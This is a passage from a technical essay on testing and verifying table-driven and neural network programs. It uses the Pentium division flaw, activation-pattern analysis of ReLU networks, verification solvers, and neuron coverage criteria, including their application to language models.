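| 7 | −0.504 | −1 |
| 8 | 3.986 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.943 | 0 (should be 2) |

At the seventh lookup, the remainder belongs in a row that contains 0, but the chip reads the row below and gets −1. Both digits are valid, but only −1 leads to the fault. At the eighth lookup, the remainder belongs in the faulty cell, but the chip again reads one row too low and gets the correct digit, 2. At the ninth lookup, the chip reads the correct row and gets the wrong digit.

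The next remainder should have been 4 × (3.943 − 3) = 3.771. Since the chip subtracted nothing, it got 15.771, which was too large for the register and wrapped round to −0.229. This is the remainder it would have had if p had been smaller by 4 at the ninth lookup. After eight multiplications by 4, that difference of 4 corresponds to 256 in the original dividend, so the Pentium had in effect divided 4195579 by 3145727.

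### How often it happened

Intel analyzed the flaw in a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* reports that the white paper put the share of operand pairs that give a wrong result at 1.14 × 10^−10, or about one in 8.8 billion. Intel calculated that a spreadsheet user who performed 1,000 divisions a day would see an error once in 27,000 years.

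Errors are much rarer than five bad cells out of 2,048 would suggest because divisions don't reach all cells equally often, as Edelman proves using Coe's reconstruction of the circuit. A division can reach a bad cell only if the divisor is in one of the five columns and its fifth to tenth binary digits after the point are all ones, which is true of about one divisor in 205. Even then, the remainder has to pass through the cell just below the bad one, and this takes at least nine lookups.

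Intel's figure assumes random operands, which real calculations don't use. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a competing processor, claimed that a spreadsheet user could see an error every 24 days. Gwennap thought this absurd, partly because IBM counted repeated recalculations of the same numbers as new divisions. But the same table could be nearly harmless for one set of inputs and quite bad for another. Pratt divided small whole numbers from which he had subtracted a millionth, such as 4.999999, and found that about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. On the other hand, Nicely points out that in more than a year nobody else among roughly a million users had noticed anything.

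In December 1994, after weeks of bad publicity, Intel offered to replace every flawed chip. The following month it announced a charge of $475 million.

### One path, too many sequences of cells

Grouping inputs by execution path puts every division in one class, because each runs the same loop 34 times. By Nicely's estimate, the class contains about 2.28 × 10^47 pairs of numbers in the chip's longest format, of which about 3 × 10^37 give wrong results. But the divisions share a computation only in that they all look up digits. One lookup leads the chip to subtract 2d and another to add d. A path condition records the outcomes of branches, so it doesn't separate these lookups.

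If a programmer replaced the table with IF statements, one for each cell, the program would return the same quotients, right and wrong, but divisions that read different cells would follow different paths. So the classes a tester gets from control flow depend on whether the programmer wrote the decisions as branches or stored them as numbers. When they are stored as numbers, as in this table or a neural network's weights, the program can treat two inputs quite differently even though they follow the same path.

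The tester can fix this by adding the table cells to the definition of the class. Two divisions then belong to the same class only if they read the same cells in the same order. All divisions in a class produce the same quotient digits, so the quotient is right for every member if those digits are all valid. A digit from a faulty cell makes the quotient wrong for every member, unless the error comes so late that rounding hides it.

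There are far too many of these classes to test. The digits determine the quotient, so divisions with clearly different quotients can't share a class. Division by 1 alone can produce 2^63 different quotients, about 9.2 × 10^18. At about two million divisions per second, the rate implied by Pratt's figures, one test per class would take roughly 146,000 years.

Testing each cell once is easy by comparison, and the Pentium had a built-in circuit for it. *Intel's $475 million error* explains that the circuit ran through the table's addresses and compared a checksum of the contents with the expected value. A flawed chip passed because it contained the values Intel had intended, which were wrong. Tests that send divisions through the table have a different weakness. Pratt observes that engineers who wrongly believe a cell is unreachable won't write a test that reaches it.

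### Checking every cell by proof

A proof can avoid checking the 10^19 sequences by considering one round of the loop at a time. King's proof for a loop relied on a statement that stays true on every repetition. Here the statement is that p lies between −8/3 d and 8/3 d. If the digit in every cell keeps p in this range, the order in which a division uses the cells does not matter, and checking 2,048 cases is enough.

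The chip can read the faulty cell from the example when p is at least 3.875, and the statement guarantees that p is at most 8/3 d, which is below 4 in this column. The digit 2 is valid if p is at least 4/3 d, which is less than 2, so 2 is valid for every remainder and divisor that lead to the cell. The digit 0 is valid only if p is at most 2/3 d, which is less than 1, so 0 is wrong for all of them. The chip would read the cell above only if p were at least 4, which the statement rules out, so that cell's contents make no difference.

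Edelman reports that Bryant (1995) automated a check of such tables that tests whether remainders stay in range. Bryant used binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent yes-or-no functions of many bits.

A check based only on the range of p would also reject the 11 missing entries that no division reaches. Strictly speaking, these are false alarms, but I think most engineers would want them reported. The 11 cells are unreachable only because of arbitrary choices between valid digits elsewhere in the table, and a later designer could change those choices without realizing that this could make the cells reachable. Intel's repair avoided the problem by putting 2 in all the unused cells as well, which also made the table's circuit about a third smaller.

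Proofs for other table-driven methods have to include the stored numbers too. The algorithm in *Correctness of the AMDK86 Floating Point Division Algorithm* starts from an approximate value of 1/d, and its formal definition includes the table of approximations. Harrison (2001), in *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, cites the Pentium flaw among the errors that explain why Intel uses formal verification. A proof about a table doesn't show that a given chip contains that table, but the Pentium's checksum was useful for checking this.

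Edelman's theorem also identifies a class of divisions that is useful on a flawed chip, those whose divisor lacks the six ones. Nicely describes the software workaround that Intel recommended, which checks for this pattern before each division. If the pattern is present, the program first multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient the same but makes the divisor safe; otherwise it divides as usual. About 98 percent of divisors lack the pattern if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. One comparison shows whether a division belongs to the class, and every division in the class runs the loop with only valid digits. The class therefore meets all four conditions, even though the table is still wrong. Finding it required analyzing the table's contents, because the loop is the same for safe and unsafe divisors.

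## Path conditions for small ReLU networks

A neural network, as programmers usually write it, multiplies, adds and applies the neuron function in the same order for every input. All inputs therefore follow one execution path, which is the same problem as in the Pentium's division loop. With the Pentium, a tester could recover useful classes by treating each table lookup as a branch, and a similar approach works for networks made of ReLU neurons.

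### A ReLU is an IF statement

Here is a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, written as a small program:

```
1   total = 2*u - v
2   if total > 0 then output = total
3   else output = 0
```

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote a whole network this way, with one IF statement per neuron. Their tool, DeepCheck, runs the resulting program on an image and records which branch it takes at each IF. This record, the image's activation pattern, lists which neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero), and identifies a path through the program.

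In some ways, networks are easier to execute symbolically than ordinary programs. They have no loops, so the execution tree is finite. Between branches, they only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights, so every formula and branch test stays linear, and the solver never has to handle a term like x³. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) proves that two of King's results carry over. The path conditions of a ReLU network partition the input space, and a symbolic run agrees with an ordinary run on every input if the arithmetic is exact. The paper's running example is a network that computes |x − y| by adding ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). If x is larger, only the first neuron is on and the formula is x − y. If y is larger, only the second is on and the formula is y − x.

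The method works because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and the analysis can branch where they meet. Smooth activation functions, which many language models use, have no such point.

### A network with four hidden neurons

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two outputs, which are the scores for class 1 and class 2. The predicted class is the one with the higher score.

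```
1   n1 = relu(x1 - x2)
2   n2 = relu(x1 + x2)
3   n3 = relu(0.5*n1 - 0.2*n2)
4   n4 = relu(-0.5*n1 + 0.1*n2)
5   y1 = n3 - n4
6   y2 = n4 - n3
```

On the input (1, −1), n1 is 2, so it is on. The total for n2 is 0, which counts as off. In the second layer, n3 is 1, and n4 is off because its total is −1. The scores are 1 and −1, so the network outputs class 1.

For which other inputs does the same reasoning hold? The neuron n1 is on exactly when x1 − x2 is positive, and n2 is off exactly when x1 + x2 is at most 0. For any input that meets both conditions, n1 equals x1 − x2 and n2 equals 0. The total for n3 is then 0.5(x1 − x2), which is positive, and the total for n4 is −0.5(x1 − x2), which is negative. The first layer therefore settles the second, and no further conditions are necessary. The scores are:

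> y1 = 0.5(x1 − x2)
> y2 = −0.5(x1 − x2)

Since x1 − x2 is positive, y1 is always the higher score. For example, the input (3, −10) meets both conditions, and the formulas give 6.5 and −6.5, so we know without running the network that it chooses class 1.

Four neurons have 16 on/off combinations, but working through the other cases in the same way shows that only six can occur. The table gives y1 for each, and y2 is always −y1.

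| n1, n2 | n3, n4 | Inputs | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | on, off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 |
| on, on | on, off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 0.3x1 > 0.7x2 | 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 |
| on, on | off, off | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 0.3x1 ≤ 0.7x2, 0.4x1 ≥ 0.6x2 | 0 |
| on, on | off, on | x1 > x2, x1 + x2 > 0, 0.4x1 < 0.6x2 | 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 |
| off, on | off, on | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 0 | −0.1x1 − 0.1x2 |
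| off, off | off, off | x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

The first two rows give class 1, and the fourth and fifth give class 2. In the other two rows the scores tie, as they do for the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 0).

### Why the formula holds for the whole pattern

A pattern is closed if, whenever it fixes a neuron, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into it. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper states that an input follows a closed pattern if and only if it satisfies a list of linear inequalities, one for each neuron in the pattern.

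The proof goes through the network layer by layer. The total for a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A neuron that is on in the pattern passes this formula to the next layer, and one that is off passes zero. The total for a second-layer neuron is a weighted sum of these formulas and zeros, so it is also a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The same argument works for every later layer. At each neuron, "on" means the formula for the total is greater than zero, and "off" means it is at most zero.

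The resulting set of inputs is convex: if two inputs follow the pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them.

Proposition 1 applies to a full pattern, which specifies whether each neuron in the network is on or off. Each output is then given by one linear formula for all inputs that follow the pattern. For a network that reads images of 784 pixels, 785 tests in general position would determine the formula, but here the tester can calculate it from the weights.

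The proposition has a second part because inputs that share formulas for the scores can still get different labels. DeepCheck exploits this by varying one pixel in an image and using a solver to find a value that keeps the activation pattern the same but changes the label. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ten training images, one of each digit, with a small network that was 92 percent accurate. They found at least one such pixel in every image. The image of a 7 had 47, and the image of a 3 had only one. Turning that pixel black made the network return 8. The same ten formulas, one for each digit, score both the original and the altered image, but the formula for 8 gives the highest score on the altered one.

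Changing one pixel doesn't turn a 3 into an 8, so the network classifies one member of the input class correctly and another incorrectly. The triangle program did the same with (5, 5, 3) and (1, 1, 5), which also followed a single path.

Proposition 1 remedies this by adding a condition. We take the activation pattern of an input that the network labels 3 and also require that the formula for 3 give the highest score. The network returns 3 for every input that meets all these conditions. In *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020) trained a network with 22 ReLUs to predict diabetes from medical records and examined one record for each of the 127 activation patterns in their training data. For 53 of these records, the full pattern alone did not guarantee the network's prediction, so the added condition was necessary.

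### Too many patterns, too few inputs in each

The larger example in the 2019 paper is ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. It uses 45 neural networks. Each takes five numbers describing the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The network that Gopinath and colleagues analyzed has six layers of 50 ReLUs.

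A ReLU network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off neurons, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of these cannot occur. The flat borders between on and off for the 50 neurons in the first layer divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can divide each existing piece into at most that many smaller ones. The six layers therefore allow at most about 1.8 × 10^38 patterns, which is still far too many to test.

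The support of a pattern is the share of inputs that follow it, under a given distribution or in a given dataset. Researchers often report it as a count. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a full pattern may fit only the input it came from and a few others very close to it, and their results support this. In one experiment, 5,532 ACAS Xu inputs produced 3,600 distinct patterns of on and off neurons up to the fifth layer, or about one pattern for every 1.5 inputs. In a network with 100 ReLUs for reading handwritten digits, a pattern that fixed the state of every ReLU fitted only one of 60,000 images.

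Full patterns therefore produce too many classes, each too small. Only 22 neurons can vary in the network of Dingliwal and colleagues, yet each pattern in the training data covers about five records.

### Fixing fewer neurons

A partial pattern fixes whether some neurons are active and leaves the others free, so more inputs can follow it. The problem is to find a pattern that leaves many neurons free but still guarantees the network's answer.

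The first of Gopinath and colleagues' two methods starts from the full pattern of one input and removes conditions. It frees whole layers, beginning with the last, and after each step uses the Reluplex solver to check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the answer. When freeing a layer would lose the guarantee, the method keeps that layer and tries to free its neurons one at a time. Starting from (1, −1) in the four-neuron network, it frees the second layer, because "n1 on, n2 off" already guarantees class 1. It can't free either of the remaining neurons. If only n1 had to be on, the input class would include (4, 3), which the network puts in class 2. If only n2 had to be off, the input class would include (−1, 0), where the scores tie.

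The second method fixes neurons at one layer only. In the example, "n3 on, n4 off" guarantees class 1, because y1 then equals n3 and y2 equals −n3. This pattern covers the first two rows of the table, including (1, −1) and (1, 0). But the two rows have different formulas, 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 and 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, so the inputs in this larger class share only the steps after the second layer. Inputs with the same pattern may also lie in separate regions. For example, "both n3 and n4 off" covers two separate wedges of the plane, one containing (2, 1) and the other (−1, 0).

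Gopinath and colleagues use decision trees to find such patterns in a large network. They run the network on many inputs and record, for each one, its answer and which neurons in the chosen layer are on. A standard algorithm then looks for a sequence of questions about single neurons ("Is neuron 12 on?") that separates the inputs by the network's answer. Any sequence that leads only to inputs for which the network gave the same answer becomes a candidate pattern.

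The illustration uses the first layer of the four-neuron network and five inputs. The inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) have n1 on and n2 off, and both are in class 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) have both neurons on, but one is in class 1 and the other in class 2, so the pattern "on, on" does not determine the class. The tree returns the pattern "n1 on, n2 off".

At this stage the pattern is only a summary of the data. To conclude that an untested input with the same pattern gets the same answer, we would need a uniformity hypothesis, as in equivalence partitioning, but here a solver can check the hypothesis for all inputs at once. If it finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues fix more neurons in the layer and try again.

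### Results on aircraft and digits

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs with known labels. The trees took about 45 seconds per layer and produced 44,971 candidate patterns, by our sum of the counts in their table. The largest, a fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict", covers about 109,000 of the inputs, or 28 percent, which is far more than 1.5 inputs per pattern.

However, Reluplex could not prove that the original pattern always leads to this advisory. The proof succeeded, within five minutes, only after the pattern was strengthened to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The paper doesn't report how many inputs follow the stronger pattern. All 3,600 of the narrow patterns that reach back to the input were also proved, in an average of a minute each. For most of the other candidates, the evidence is that no input in the data contradicted them.

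The strengthened pattern helped in proofs about the network. One requirement is that the advisory be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is at least 36,000 feet away, within certain ranges of direction, heading and speed. Proving this directly took Reluplex 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues split the proof in two, first showing that every such input follows the pattern at the fifth layer, and then that every input with the pattern gets the advisory. The two parts took seven minutes in total. A second requirement covered a larger region, and its direct proof had not finished after 12 hours. No single pattern covered the region, so they divided it into pieces and checked these in parallel. The slowest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

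The digit experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. On a network with ten layers of ten ReLUs, the first method produced 22 patterns with supports between 1 and 3,904 images. Decision trees produced eight more, with supports between 3,075 and 19,962. The highest supports, 19,962 for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1, are puzzling because the training set contains only about 6,000 images of each digit. Either the network mislabels many thousands of images or these counts measure something else.

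Some attempted proofs failed because Reluplex found a counterexample, an image that followed the candidate pattern but got a different label. The counterexamples looked similar to images the network had labeled as expected.

For a larger digit network, Gopinath and colleagues skipped the proofs and kept patterns that were right often enough on 5,000 validation images. If an image follows one of these patterns at an early layer, the program returns the pattern's label instead of running the remaining layers. Using patterns that were at least 98 percent accurate on the validation images cut the running time by 22 percent. Accuracy fell from 99.43 to 99.03 percent, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97.

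### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that automates the decision-tree method. Its rules can set thresholds for a neuron's value instead of just requiring the neuron to be on or off. The tool can also apply the rules while a network is in use, and it calls a newer solver, Marabou, to prove them.

The proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do. Prophecy collects the training images that follow a rule and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and of each neuron at the chosen layer, among those images. It then uses Marabou to check whether any input within these ranges gets a different label. A new image can follow the rule but fall outside the ranges, and then the proof doesn't apply to it. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the neuron values to those of a single training image and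 tries again. If that fails, it also fixes the pixels to those of that image. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one image, whose label is already known.

Gopinath and colleagues report a rule for the digit 5 that Marabou proved in 15 seconds. It covers 4,332 training images, and every test image that satisfied it was a correctly labeled 5. But the rule concerns a ten-neuron layer that appears to hold the network's final scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and every other score except 9's to be below 1,779. The rule therefore comes close to assuming what the proof was supposed to establish, that 5 has the highest score. The 2019 paper had warned that patterns too near the output are uninteresting.

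A rule for the digit 2 used on/off conditions at the previous layer, which has 32 neurons. Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and timed out on the other three, after 20 minutes in all. The rule had held for all 917 training images that met its conditions, but 5 percent of the test images that met them were not correctly labeled 2s.

They also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and has a far more complex structure than a digit classifier. They looked for rules that predict whether CLIP correctly distinguishes cars from trucks, using 263,168 neuron values per image, and checked these rules only against data. CLIP correctly classified all 277 training images that satisfied the rule for correct answers. On the test images, the rule's predictions were right 67 percent of the time. The percentages they report imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test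 images correctly, which is also 67 percent, so the rule did no better than picking test images at random.

### What solvers can prove in 2026

Solvers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, partly because they avoid checking patterns one at a time. Suppose we want to check whether the four-neuron network assigns class 1 to every input within 0.1 of (1, −1) in each coordinate. The total for n1 is then between 1.8 and 2.2, so n1 is on. The total for n2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so n2 can be on or off, but its output is at most 0.2 either way. The total for n3 is therefore at least 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.86, and the total for n4 is at most −0.5 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.88. So n3 is on and n4 is off. This shows that the network assigns class 1 to all these inputs, and we did not have to treat the two cases for n2 separately.

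The tool α,β-CROWN combines more refined bounds of this kind with branching, which it needs when the bounds are too loose to give an answer. It came first in the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The benchmarks still included ACAS Xu, alongside much larger image classifiers. The organizers nevertheless call neural network verification an open problem.

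Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run in floating point, so a proof can fail to match the running network, as the formula for SUM did. Ladner and colleagues explain that when scores are nearly tied, the software that runs the network can determine whether an input counts as a counterexample. For 2026 they fixed the software version and created a separate category for counterexamples that miss the required output by less than 0.0001. This made the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the underlying problem.

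The other limit is the size of the classes. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. This class is a neighborhood around one tested image, and it has to be small. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows a training image of a 1 that the network misread as an 8 after each pixel changed by at most 0.2. Any neighborhood around that image in which the label stays the same must therefore allow changes of less than 0.2 per pixel, while even the nearest test image of a 1 can lie much further away. The paper reports that neighborhoods around the training images covered none of the test images.

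They therefore used partial activation patterns instead. For each digit, they fixed only the neurons that had the same state, on or off, for nearly all of its training images. The table shows how the pattern for 0 changes with the share of training images for which a neuron must have the same state to be included.

| Required agreement | Test images of 0 that follow the pattern (of 980) | Images of other digits that follow it |
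|---|---|---|
| 100% | 967 | 20 |
| 99% | 775 | 1 |
| 95% | 376 | 0 |
| 90% | 111 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold adds neurons to the pattern, which excludes the other digits but also most of the 0s. Geng and colleagues checked patterns with Marabou and found one that covers up to 84 percent of test images and provably always gives the same label. This is probably the best result so far for large input classes in a network, though only for small images of ten digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) presents a method that searches for the pattern with the fewest conditions that still guarantees the label. The method can estimate such patterns for larger models, but proving them is impractical with current solvers.

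### A label has no formula to compare it with

All these proofs concern what the network returns. To conclude that the network is right, we also need to know the correct output for every input in the class.

For ACAS Xu, people can sometimes supply this. The requirement about distant aircraft states the correct advisory for a whole region of inputs, so proving that the network meets it shows that the network is right throughout that region. Gopinath and colleagues also converted some of their patterns into ranges for the five inputs, which are easy to judge because there are only five and each has a physical meaning. They showed these ranges to experts on the system. For a particular distance, direction and heading, the advisory was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. The experts confirmed that this was correct and said they hadn't known it before.

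Anyone could see the mistake in the faulty squaring program by comparing 2x with x². Nobody can do this for images, because although Proposition 1 gives ten formulas for a digit network, each with 784 coefficients, there are no correct formulas to compare them with. Geng and colleagues point out that writing a proper specification in terms of pixels would be no easier than programming a digit reader by hand, and people train networks because they can't do that.

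Without a specification, the inference from a tested image to a new one loses most of its value. To find out whether a new image follows a pattern, we have to run at least part of the network on it, and running the rest would give us its label directly. The proof that every image with this pattern gets the label 1 then adds only that similar images get the same label. It doesn't show whether that label is correct, which is what the tester wanted to know.

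Geng and colleagues describe an MNIST test image that the dataset labels 7, although it follows a pattern that, according to their proof, always leads to the label 1. They suspect that the dataset may be wrong. The proof cannot settle the question, because it would be just as valid if the person who wrote the digit had meant a 7.

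## Neuron coverage as a substitute for path coverage

A ReLU network with a few hundred neurons has too many activation patterns to test each one. Testers of ordinary programs have the same problem with paths and usually settle for a weaker coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of a program the tests must run. For example, they may require tests to run every line or to take both branches of every IF. Requiring tests to run every line is useless for a network as programmers usually write it, because a single input runs almost all of the lines.

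In 2017, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana suggested counting neurons instead of paths. Their tool DeepXplore measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test turns on. Software engineers have since proposed about a dozen refinements. We can draw conclusions about untested inputs from full coverage only if the network behaves similarly on inputs that exercise the same units.

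### Full coverage of five neurons

The network below has two inputs and five ReLU neurons. Suppose it should return |x| + |y|, but training left some of the weights wrong.

```
1   n1 = relu(x)
2   n2 = relu(-x)
3   n3 = relu(y)
4   n4 = relu(-y)
5   n5 = relu(x + y - 1)
6   score = 0.5*n1 + 1.5*n2 + n3 + 0.5*n4 + 0.5*n5
```

| Input | Neurons that are on | Score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
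| (2, 1) | n1, n3, n5 | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | n2, n4 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | n1, n4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | n1, n3, n5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The test (2, 1) turns on three of the five neurons, so neuron coverage is 60 percent. Adding (−1, −1) raises coverage to 100 percent, and the network passes both tests. But it fails on (2, −1), which turns on two neurons that the tests had only turned on separately. If neither input is zero, seven activation patterns can occur in this network, and the two tests cover two of them.

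The failure on (2, 2) is worse for the method, because this input turns on exactly the same neurons as (2, 1). For every input with this pattern, the network returns x + 1.5y − 0.5, which equals x + y only when y is 1, so the test at (2, 1) passed by coincidence, as the faulty squaring program did at x = 2.

### Finer criteria

A stricter version of the criterion is based on how strongly each neuron responds. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest value on the training data, divides that range into equal sections, and requires a test in every section. If n3 ranged from 0 to 6 in training and the tester uses four sections, the value 1 falls in the first section and the value 2 in the second. The tester then has to add a test like (2, 2), which exposes the fault. Related criteria require tests that push a neuron outside its training range or make it one of the most active in its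 layer.

Other criteria are based on how neurons affect each other. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The paper's example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Suppose one input makes a > 3 true, b = 0 false and c ≠ 4 true, and another differs only in making a > 3 false. The decision changes from true to false, so the first condition caused the change. Four tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

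Sign-sign coverage, the network version, treats a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two inputs cover the pair if both neurons switch between on and off while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays on or stays off. Sun and colleagues prove that this is stricter than neuron coverage, since tests that cover every pair also turn on every neuron in the later layers.

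But the sign-sign criterion doesn't isolate causes as MC/DC does. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the first neuron of one layer goes from 0.4 to off, the other two keep their states, and the first neuron of the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14 and switches off. The pair therefore counts as covered. The weight between them is 2, so losing the 0.4 would only have lowered the total from 0.8 to 0, which Sun and colleagues still count as on. The rest of the fall comes from another neuron in the earlier layer, which has a weight of −7 and stayed on while its output rose from 0 to 2. This can't happen with true-or-false conditions, because a condition that keeps its state also keeps its value. Sun and colleagues define three further criteria for changes in value, but these don't fix the sign-sign criterion.

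The closest imitation of path coverage requires tests to produce every on/off combination along each chain of neurons through consecutive layers. A network with six layers of 50 neurons, like the one for drone collision avoidance, has 500,000 chains of three neurons. Each chain has eight combinations, which makes four million requirements. The number of requirements grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

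### How easily tests reach full coverage

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, report that Sun and colleagues found 25 random inputs enough to bring neuron coverage close to 100 percent. In their own experiments, two inputs activated every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network for reading digits. They then found many more inputs that the network got wrong, even though the first two had already achieved full neuron coverage.

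Saturation this fast doesn't happen in every network. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage that standard test sets of 10,000 images achieve. Some of their results, in percent, are:

| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron above 0 | 100 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Each neuron above 0.5 | 31.0 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
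| Each neuron above 0.75 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 14.0 |
| 10 sections per neuron | 95.0 | 85.3 | 98.8 |
| 1,000 sections per neuron | 60.2 | 54.3 | 71.2 |
| Sign-sign | 5.8 | 44.2 | 24.7 |

Running all 10,000 images left almost a tenth of the neurons in LeNet-4 uncovered. Coverage depends even more on the threshold than on the network. For ResNet20, which classifies small color photographs, the same tests cover nearly all the neurons at a threshold of 0.5 but leave many uncovered at 0.75. The network's errors don't determine which threshold is right, so a tester can get almost any coverage figure by changing the threshold.

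Usman and colleagues explain why a single activation is so uninformative. Reaching a line of an ordinary program for the first time is informative because most tests skip it, whereas every test of a network exercises almost every neuron, and the differences in behavior come from the neurons' values. Their tool therefore also counts how many tests cover each unit.

### Do inputs that exercise the same units behave alike?

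*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) attributes the success of coverage in ordinary programs to two properties. Inputs that cover the same part of a program form a homogeneous class, so testers can avoid redundant tests. High coverage also makes the tests diverse, so they reach rare cases that may contain errors. The earlier examples show that these classes are often not homogeneous even in ordinary programs, but a branch at least gives a reason to expect homogeneity. Li and colleagues see no comparable structure in a neural network.

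*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper by Li and three of the same colleagues, examines where adversarial examples fall. These are inputs altered slightly so that the network gives them a different label. The paper reports that they occur throughout the finely divided classes that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse. If a class contains an adversarial example, passing a test on a natural image in that class doesn't show that the network is right on the rest of the class. Most classes contain no natural image to test. Dividing the classes further doesn't fix this shortage, because it spreads the same natural images over more classes.

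Several groups have nevertheless found many errors with tests designed for high coverage. Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit-recognition networks, each at least 97 percent accurate. The tests covered 86.7 to 100 percent of the neuron pairs under the sign-sign criterion, and 5.8 to 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial examples. But their method looks for the smallest change to an image that covers the next neuron pair. A search for small changes may well find adversarial examples without any coverage target, so these figures alone don't show how much the criterion contributed.

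In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of neuron coverage more directly by generating tests intended to increase it. Higher coverage made the tests find fewer defects, made their inputs look less natural, and made the network's predictions favor particular classes more strongly.

One plausible explanation is that natural inputs rarely activate the last few neurons, so a search for inputs that do activate them has to distort the input. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they required neurons to exceed the range of values seen in training. Of the resulting tests, 22.7 percent were adversarial examples, but these differed far more from the original images than the adversarial examples found with sign-sign coverage. Errors on badly distorted images are weak evidence of how the network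 will handle the images it receives in use.

Some researchers had hoped that testing and retraining a network for high coverage would make it harder to fool. Dong, Zhang and colleagues investigated this and gave their finding as the title of their 2019 paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied seven coverage criteria to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It reports results mainly for BERT (110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The models performed four classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and two text-generation tasks. Varying the thresholds and numbers of sections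 turns the seven criteria into eleven settings, which gives 33 combinations across the three models.

In a transformer, a unit has a separate value for each token of a text. Ren and colleagues average these values over the whole text before measuring coverage. A unit that responds strongly to one word in a long text may therefore count as inactive. Two texts can also count as covering the same units even though the model processed their words quite differently.

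Their main experiment separates the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of novelty. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. The first added noise that didn't change the model's label, as when "How" became "Htow" in a question. In the second, the alteration caused the model to change its label, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the second set to the original texts should increase coverage much more than adding the first.

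Erroneous texts increased coverage only slightly more than noisy ones did. Ren and colleagues put the difference at 0.32 percent in one place and 0.28 percent in another, and the averages in their table give 0.23 percentage points, but the conclusion is the same. By the table's averages, the noisy texts increased coverage by 4.6 points and the erroneous ones by 4.8, so about 95 percent of the increase came simply from adding new texts. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations, so the effect seems real, but it is too small for a tester to tell from coverage whether a set of inputs contains errors.

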